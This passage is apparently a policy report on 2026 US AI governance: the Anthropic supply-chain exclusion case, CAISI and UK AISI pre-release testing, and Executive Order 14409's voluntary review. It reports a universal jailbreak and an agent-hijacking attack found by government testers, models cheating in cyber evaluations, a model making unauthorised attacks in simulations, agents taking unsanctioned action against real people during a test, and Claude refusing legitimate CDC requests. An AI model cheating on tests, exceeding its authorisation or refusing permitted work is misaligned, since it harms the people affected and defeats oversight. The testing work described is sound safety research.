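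Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic is excluded from the department's supply chain, but the rest of the government may use its products.

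### Whether the department had a security case

The department's best argument is about reliability. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work during an operation, and a supplier that keeps conditions on lawful uses makes that less certain. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that judges may review national security decisions but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty such a supplier creates.

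The technical evidence for the danger was weak. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The restrictions were only written terms. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim and warned instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. Any AI supplier could do that, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other such model.

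Officials also kept dealing with the company they had called a threat. On 4 March, the day the designation letters arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that by May the administration was defending the designation in court while looking for ways to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats. The possibility that a useful supplier is also unreliable would be a good reason to limit where the military uses Claude, but it hardly explains a ban at the National Endowment for the Arts.

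Nobody disputed that the department could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The department answered that ending its own contracts would leave Claude in subcontractors' products. This is a real gap and probably the strongest reason for using a supply-chain law, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it. Lin also noted that the ordinary suspension and debarment rules for contractors already restrict most subcontracts above $45,000. Those rules normally give the company notice and a chance to answer first.

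### Contract terms aimed at security

Other procurement rules have a clearer connection to security. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memorandum requires agencies' contracts to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Agencies had about six months before the terms had to appear in new requests for bids. An OMB memorandum from December 2025 deals with political neutrality in models' answers, not security.

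In March 2026 GSA proposed a clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" for companies that sell through its main purchasing schedule. The draft would have required them to protect government data, report security incidents and use American AI systems. It also included a licence for the government to use the AI for any lawful government purpose, the same kind of term Anthropic had just refused. A developer would have had to accept the security terms and the licence together.

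These terms protect the government's own data and systems, but they do little to stop a fraudster with an ordinary subscription to the same model unless the developer applies the stricter controls to everyone.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes their report, which calls American companies' growing use of the Chinese models a security risk. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years.

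The proposal is closer than the Anthropic case to what worried Congress in 2010, which was attacks through a globalised technology industry. It would also work differently, because someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer. A ban would therefore have to bind the contractor that uses the model, and that contractor would need to know which models its software suppliers had built on, as defence companies did with Claude. If the ban covered only the use of Chinese models to perform federal contracts, a company could still use them elsewhere. A ban modelled on Hegseth's post would prohibit that use too.

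Either version could reduce the risk that a hidden flaw in a Chinese model harms a federal system, but would not stop an attacker from downloading the model. The chairs' report is a nonbinding recommendation, so it has no response time or effect to measure yet.

### Speed, reach and punishment

The speed of procurement depends on the form it takes, although the usual argument for it is that it is quick and spares the rest of the economy from regulation. Excluding Anthropic took a day, the OMB data terms took about six months to reach new requests for bids, and Anthropic's clearance took a year and a half. Exclusion was the fastest, but it also had the widest effects outside government and gave the supplier the least opportunity to respond. According to its brief in the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic did not receive one of the documents behind the designation until 19 March, ten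 days after it had sued.

Procurement regulates AI developers in practice, though not formally. Every developer that wants military customers now faces the "any lawful use" term, which Congress did not vote on.

Procurement rules also give the government leverage only over companies that want its business. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, has little reason to care about an American contract clause. Anthropic wanted government business but still turned down the department's terms, with a $200 million agreement at stake. The department lost a supplier by excluding Anthropic and did not get the unrestricted use of Claude it had asked for. In June the Commerce Department turned to export controls against Anthropic. These controls apply whether or not a company sells to the government.

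Officials can also use exclusion to punish a company. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and cited their own posts, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the designation was constitutional, so the law on this point is unsettled and other companies have to plan for both possibilities. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In California, 38 people who work at major AI companies told the court that the measures would discourage experts from debating AI's dangers, including its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

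This could weaken the safeguards that other parts of government want developers to build. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice, but government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode against the company. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will sometimes block legitimate requests from officials. If "deny" simply means declining to allow something, an agency could argue that such a filter makes its developer a supply-chain risk.

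Judges may well resist that step, since the September case concerned contractual limits on a military customer rather than a filter against criminals. A developer could find out whether they would only by going to court after an agency had excluded it, and Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

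## Agreements that let government test models before release

The Commerce Department has mostly asked developers to cooperate, whereas the Department of War tried to dictate terms to one. Commerce uses access agreements that let its testing body, CAISI, examine developers' models. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, as outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate the companies' models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

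The government did not publish the agreements, so outsiders have to infer the terms from the announcement and from developers' accounts of similar tests. OpenAI's accounts are unusually detailed.

### What an agreement contains

| Term | CAISI's agreements of May 2026, as announced | OpenAI's tests with CAISI and Britain's AISI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Models before and after release | A near-final version, and sometimes the released product |
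| Safeguards | Developers frequently reduce or remove them | A second version that refuses less; some monitoring and account bans switched off |
| Time allowed | Not announced | For biological safeguards, about three months, with roughly weekly meetings |
| Secrecy | Testing can take place in classified environments | Testers saw unreleased safeguards and internal policies |
| Findings | Evaluators share information with the developer, which decides what to change | OpenAI made fixes and published a summary |

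Developers remove safeguards for testing because a model that refuses to write an attack may be unable to write it, or may be able to but trained to refuse. With a version that refuses less, testers can measure what the model is able to do. To find out whether an attacker could get that help from the public version, they need to test with the safeguards on.

Extra access also makes testing faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes letting AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests, so that AISI could see why an attack had failed and adjust it. OpenAI points out that real attackers don't have this access and would have found it much harder to discover some of the failures AISI found.

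Classified testing lets CAISI bring in people from other agencies. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security who give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them. CAISI's agreements are meant to produce what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so a bad test result does not by itself stop a launch.

The announcement does not specify how long before a launch CAISI receives the model or who decides what the public learns, and both matter a great deal. The timing matters because a flaw found two days before release is unlikely to be fixed in time.

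### The 2024 agreements and what became of them

The first American agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The American and British institutes published their first joint test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 82 days after the signing. A test of OpenAI's o1 followed a month later.

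The memoranda built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the testing continued. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. A month later, CAISI was looking for security flaws in an OpenAI product. By May 2026 it had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the partners, but they are most likely OpenAI and Anthropic.

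A non-binding memorandum thus outlasted the executive order behind it, probably because both sides benefited from it. The office itself has been less stable. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that CAISI has since been renamed again, probably because of an executive order telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* mentions. Its job still includes negotiating voluntary agreements.

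### One test from start to finish

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave CAISI and AISI two versions each. One closely matched the planned release, and the other refused fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI reported the test results in the model's system card, the document on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.

CAISI found that GPT-5.5 was better than earlier GPT models at finding vulnerabilities and solving hacking puzzles. Its experts also questioned the model by hand, switching to the less restricted version when the normal one refused. They saw only a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI coding model. The card does not include any scores from CAISI.

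The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. The first was a set of narrow tasks, each isolating a single hacking skill. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five tries 90.5% of the time (±12.9 points), compared with 71.4% (±19.8 points) for GPT-5.4. On a single try, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The five-try percentages and margins are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 and GPT-5.4 15. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on these tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error.

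AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model has to complete 32 steps in sequence. An expert would need about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never done so, and the best result by any model at that point was three in ten. One success in ten shows that the model can complete the range, but is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone had got it inside. The simulation had no defenders watching, and the model failed on a second range that imitated an industrial control system.

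AISI then tested the safeguards. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing a model's safeguards across many different harmful requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

OpenAI responded with several updates to its safeguards, which the card does not list. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration error. OpenAI's other outside testers helped check later versions, and the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks confirmed in their campaigns. This does not show whether the launch version also blocked AISI's jailbreaks.

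OpenAI also reserved some abilities, such as large-scale vulnerability research and combining several flaws into one attack, for security professionals it had verified. The card describes this as a response to the model's greater abilities and does not attribute the idea to AISI.

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Its team then combined them with agent hijacking, which means feeding an agent malicious instructions through the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

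AISI's work on biological misuse took longer, from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI retrained some of its filters, fixed how it enforced its policies and closed gaps that had let harmful material escape moderation. OpenAI says that by the end AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, which would probably get an ordinary user banned. This is OpenAI's own account of its improvements, although NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) supports the general claim that the government's tests led to fixes at both companies.

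### How CAISI and AISI differ

AISI started with much more money than CAISI. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in its 2024 budget. These sums are old and cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to the present gap. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and in February 2026 it reported that its grants programme for alignment research had reached £27 million, including partners' contributions. CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies through TRAINS, so its headcount would understate the expertise available to it.

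The access given to CAISI and UK AISI looks similar. Both received the same kinds of GPT-5.5 versions, and CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to models, filters and training data. AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and later signed an agreement with Microsoft on the day CAISI announced its three agreements. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the purposes of its work with developers as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems.

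They differ most clearly in what they publish. AISI has released evaluations of American models by name, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and some of its findings are unwelcome to the developers it depends on for access. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is decent evidence that the voluntary arrangement has not stopped AISI from publishing unfavourable results.

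CAISI's recent public assessments concern Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with American models included mainly for comparison, according to NIST's list of its publications. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. US Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter released by his office (2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

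Any pause was short or did not cover Chinese models, since CAISI published an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July. Some secrecy is reasonable, because nobody should publish a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. But AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 contained no instructions for attackers, and a hospital could have used the scores to decide how quickly to improve its defences.

### What a test before release can miss

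When a state-sponsored group used Claude Code for its espionage campaign in September 2025, Anthropic's agreement with the American institute was already a year old. The group gave the model a series of innocent-looking tasks. A tester who sends a model plainly malicious requests may never see a pattern like this, which is visible only when someone monitors real accounts over time.

Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. AISI capped how much text GPT-5.5 could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get further. Cheating by models can distort scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Methods for measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a person, are still unsettled, and CAISI is taking comments on a draft guide until February 2027.

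Test results go out of date quickly. In April, the best model had completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. By July, the two best models had completed it in six and seven, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

That assessment also shows that a government can test a model even when it has no leverage over the developer. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, the same result GPT-5.5 had achieved three months earlier. On average it reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In another test, which used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of its attempts in either test.

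NIST does not mention any changes Moonshot made in response. The testers could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called their results preliminary.

Ongoing testing would help with several of these problems. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after the product was already public, and OpenAI argues that long collaborations yield more than single tests before a launch. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues much the same.

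Testing has its own dangers. In 2026, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cyber evaluations. AISI disclosed the incident and later tightened the security of its testing systems. A government that asks for models with the safeguards removed needs a secure place to run them.

### Quick to sign and easy to leave

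CAISI announced its three agreements 28 days after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. NIST did not say that Mythos prompted them, and signing them does not show that they had a practical effect. The testing of GPT-5.5 is better evidence of speed. CAISI and AISI tested it before its launch, within about two weeks of the Mythos announcement. They could do so because they already had trained staff, tests and a working relationship with OpenAI. An access agreement therefore helps a government respond quickly mainly if it was signed before the emergency.

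These agreements take nothing away from lawful users, and they give government engineers direct experience with the models, which few other instruments do. Their fairness is harder to judge because each company negotiates privately, and a smaller developer cannot look up what CAISI would expect of it.

The main weakness of these agreements is that a developer can decline to sign, or stop cooperating later. The announcements of 2024 and 2026 cover five American developers, but not Meta. A company that withdrew would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with officials who have stronger powers, but it would not break any law. The European Commission, by contrast, has a legal right to evaluate the most capable models.

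CAISI could gain some leverage over developers through procurement. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. If models had to pass a test to appear there, a developer that refused testing would lose sales.

### Warning the people who have to respond

A test protects people outside the company only if somebody acts on the result. The developer can improve its safeguards, but hospitals and utilities also need to know if a model can break into weakly defended networks, preferably before similar models become widely available. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a system for sharing such findings in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, can serve both harmful and legitimate ends.

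One proposal is based on a practice in computer security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it. Anyone who finds evidence of a dangerous capability, whether a developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a central coordinator. Some reports could be mandatory. The coordinator would decide which reports are serious and pass them to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to analyse the threat and prepare for it.

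The analogy is imperfect because a software maker can usually remove a flaw with an update, whereas a hospital cannot remove an ability from somebody else's model. It can only fix its own weaknesses, which may take months. This makes an early warning more valuable and a leak more harmful.

Parts of such a system now exist. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and TRAINS lets experts in other agencies hear about CAISI's tests. AISI has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting the practices for disclosing software flaws to cover flaws in AI safeguards. Anthropic warned and equipped defenders of its own choosing through Project Glasswing.

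Testers lack a dependable way to pass their findings to defenders outside government. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and the announcement set no rule for who must be told about a dangerous result. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share certain classified assessments with developers and researchers. The Kimi K3 assessment came closest to a public early warning. CAISI and AISI published it four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights, which is rarely enough time to repair a network.

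## The voluntary review set up by Executive Order 14409

Each developer negotiates its own access agreement with CAISI, a civilian testing body. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, aims to create a single procedure for the models most useful to hackers and gives national security agencies the leading role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models the procedure covers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

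Section 3 of the order sets up the voluntary review. Section 2 tells agencies to strengthen computer systems, partly through patching directives and a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 4 contains the instruction to prosecutors. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to use existing funds (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May with technology executives present. He cancelled because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, Newsday reported. The signed version shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

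The order does not mention Mythos Preview, but Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal Center for American Progress, says in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the Mythos announcement triggered it. The order came 56 days after the announcement.

### The terms of section 3

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a classified process for testing how good a model is at advanced hacking. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

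The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trusted partners are organisations that receive a powerful model before the public does. Early access is intended to help protect critical infrastructure, including hospitals, banks and utilities. Access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

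In the Federal Register text, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access to the model, so it caps only the first part of any delay before public release.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order, and neither can a hospital that officials leave off the list of partners.

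### An imaginary release, date by date

Suppose a developer called Larkspur wants to release a model called Heron in early 2027. The dates below are invented, and only the 30-day limit comes from the order.

| Date (2027) | Step | How Larkspur could decline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Larkspur asks whether Heron is covered | Never ask |
| 15 January | The NSA director decides that it is | Release Heron anyway, since the order sets no penalty |
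| 25 January | The government gets access to Heron | Refuse access, or offer fewer than 30 days |
| 10 February | Larkspur and officials agree on a list of trusted partners | Reject the officials' suggestions and choose its own partners, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing |
| 24 February | The 30 days end and the partners receive Heron | Skip this stage and release Heron to everyone |
| 24 March | Larkspur releases Heron to the public | Choose a different date |

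The whole process takes 79 days, and the order limits only 30 of them. If open-weight competitors are only months behind, the delay hurts Larkspur commercially, but it also gives the partners valuable time to repair their systems before attackers can download a similar model.

If Larkspur never asked, the NSA might not see Heron until launch day, unless CAISI had access under a separate agreement. The Congressional Research Service warns of such gaps if major developers do not take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

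A developer that declines the review also gives up a say in who becomes a trusted partner, and may annoy officials who have other powers over it.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, 116 days after the Mythos announcement. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The framework is unclassified, although the benchmark is classified. A White House official reportedly said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

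On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to it. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from unnamed people familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition.

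The order refers to models "under development", but developers are reportedly supposed to submit a version as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to the released model, but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

Officials from several agencies would run the review in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit employees' use of the models. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, an issue that earlier proposals for governing AI often overlooked. The word could also mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders.

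Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This is an odd gap for a policy on misuse, because a review before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous model's weights private. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai would probably not join a voluntary American review, but American companies that publish weights are unsure whether they can submit their models.

Several groups have asked to see the text. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, filed Freedom of Information Act requests on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It wants the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants, the criteria for trusted partners and the legal basis, but not the classified thresholds.

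On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump with a similar request. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The other signatories range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, and include Conner's think tank. The organisations accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

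The framework was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

No public release is on record as of early December. By then the White House was setting deadlines under a separate accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord's six signatories are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

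### Who has taken part and which releases waited

The clearest delay came before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to "a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, so the request delayed the public release by about 12 days. If this counts as the order's first practical effect, the response took 80 days from the Mythos announcement.

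Accounts differ on who chose GPT-5.6's first users. OpenAI said that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, says the federal government vetted the partners, and PYMNTS says the administration approved them. If RANE or PYMNTS is right, an official could have kept a company off the list.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was now running an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported. The government did have some experts, since CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 before its launch in April. But CAISI's agreements did not specify who could delay a release, or on what grounds.

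When Anthropic's Mythos 5 came back online that summer, it also went first to government-designated trusted partners. The release was under the Commerce Department's compulsory export-control order, so it shows that officials had adopted the idea of trusted partners but not that Anthropic had volunteered for a review.

It is much harder to tell what has happened since August. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to take part, but the government has not published a list of participants, the names of the models reviewed or the length of each review. OpenAI had released another model, Astra, by early September. Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief" that every new frontier release goes through the review. Lawyers use that phrase for something they think is true but cannot yet prove.

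The public record shows one confirmed delay at the government's request, of about 12 days, and no evidence of whether the review has prevented any misuse. Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what the partners repaired during their head start, and they do not yet know who the partners are.

### Whether the review is a licence in practice

Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in his October article for Lawfare, a publication on national security law. His reasons, set out in the earlier article for his think tank, can be separated into four premises.

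He describes a licensing regime as one in which the government sets the standards that models must meet, and decides who gets early access to the models and when companies may release them. This description is reasonable, but it leaves out that most licensing regimes make it illegal to proceed without a licence. Under the order, Larkspur could lawfully release Heron without asking anyone.

Conner argues that the administration now does all of these things. The GPT-5.6 episode is good evidence of this for timing and early access, because OpenAI changed its launch against its preference and waited for approval. The evidence for standards is weaker. A model that reaches the NSA's threshold becomes eligible for review, but nothing public shows that it must then pass a test before release.

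The third premise is that companies cannot safely refuse. Conner sees the June export-control order, which forced two Anthropic models offline, as an implicit threat to every developer. He adds that OpenAI had already watched the Department of War punish Anthropic in their contract dispute. His argument depends most on this premise, because companies could freely decline the review if refusing carried no penalty.

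He is probably right that OpenAI noticed, but he is inferring its motive. According to RANE, OpenAI said it was cooperating because that was the best way to get the model to more people, and it objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default. A company might also cooperate because it wants government contracts or worries about what hackers would do with its model.

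Finally, he points out that Congress never explicitly authorised such a system and that outsiders cannot check how officials use it. He imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Under unpublished criteria, the Democrats might never find out, and the order would give them no right to challenge the decision. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

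Conner concludes that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. Commentators with quite different politics had reached similar conclusions. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology, described the order as creating an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Lee (2026) made the point three days later in his headline, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

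According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration defends the framework as voluntary and as balancing American leadership in AI against threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The wording of section 3(c) supports this defence. However, Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. Section 3(c) therefore did not give up any power that the president had.

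Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law for its June order, so the order did not breach section 3(c), although Conner calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the clause. The promise that the review is voluntary therefore does not protect a company that declines it from action under other laws.

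For about 12 days in the summer, GPT-5.6 was in much the same position as a product waiting for a licence. It is less clear that the August framework works this way. If a developer refused the review and released a covered model anyway, whether it was punished would help settle the question.

Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with compulsory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

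### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, would keep the review but change who does the checking. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu and published on 9 October 2026, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no expert outside the process can catch it.

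Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. These bodies work mainly for the government under agreements that restrict outside business, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federal programme for approving cloud services has a similar arrangement, in which outside assessors report to the agencies that decide.

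Under the proposal, the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. They have little reason to please OpenAI or Google, but the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already pays them. A centre might therefore hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong. Even so, a second team of experts would catch some mistakes that a single agency would miss.

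Liu concedes that another assessor adds time and resources to the process, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. In the imaginary calendar, an assessor who took two weeks to check whether Heron was covered would delay the public release from 24 March to 7 April. The agencies could avoid the delay by having the assessor check the benchmark in advance instead of checking every model, but they would have less protection against mistakes in applying the benchmark.

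Under the other proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. The criteria might, for example, admit companies that run regional power grids or maintain widely used encryption software. A small utility could then see whether it qualified and what it had to improve, and could cite the criteria if it was rejected. This proposal would add little or no time to each review, since NIST would write the criteria only once.

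### What secrecy protects and whom it favours

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the tests used unrepaired software flaws, publishing the tests would reveal those flaws to attackers. A public threshold might help a criminal find the most capable model that the government had decided not to cover, or help a developer train a model to score just below the line. The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive model details and data on cyber threats collected in federal systems could attract hackers. That risk is a reason to guard the data closely, but not to hide the rules of the review.

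Secrecy about the rest of the framework is harder to justify. An attacker would learn little from knowing how long a review lasts, which agency runs it or how a company applies to be a partner. Critics have mostly not objected to the benchmark's secrecy, and the White House has acknowledged that the framework is unclassified.

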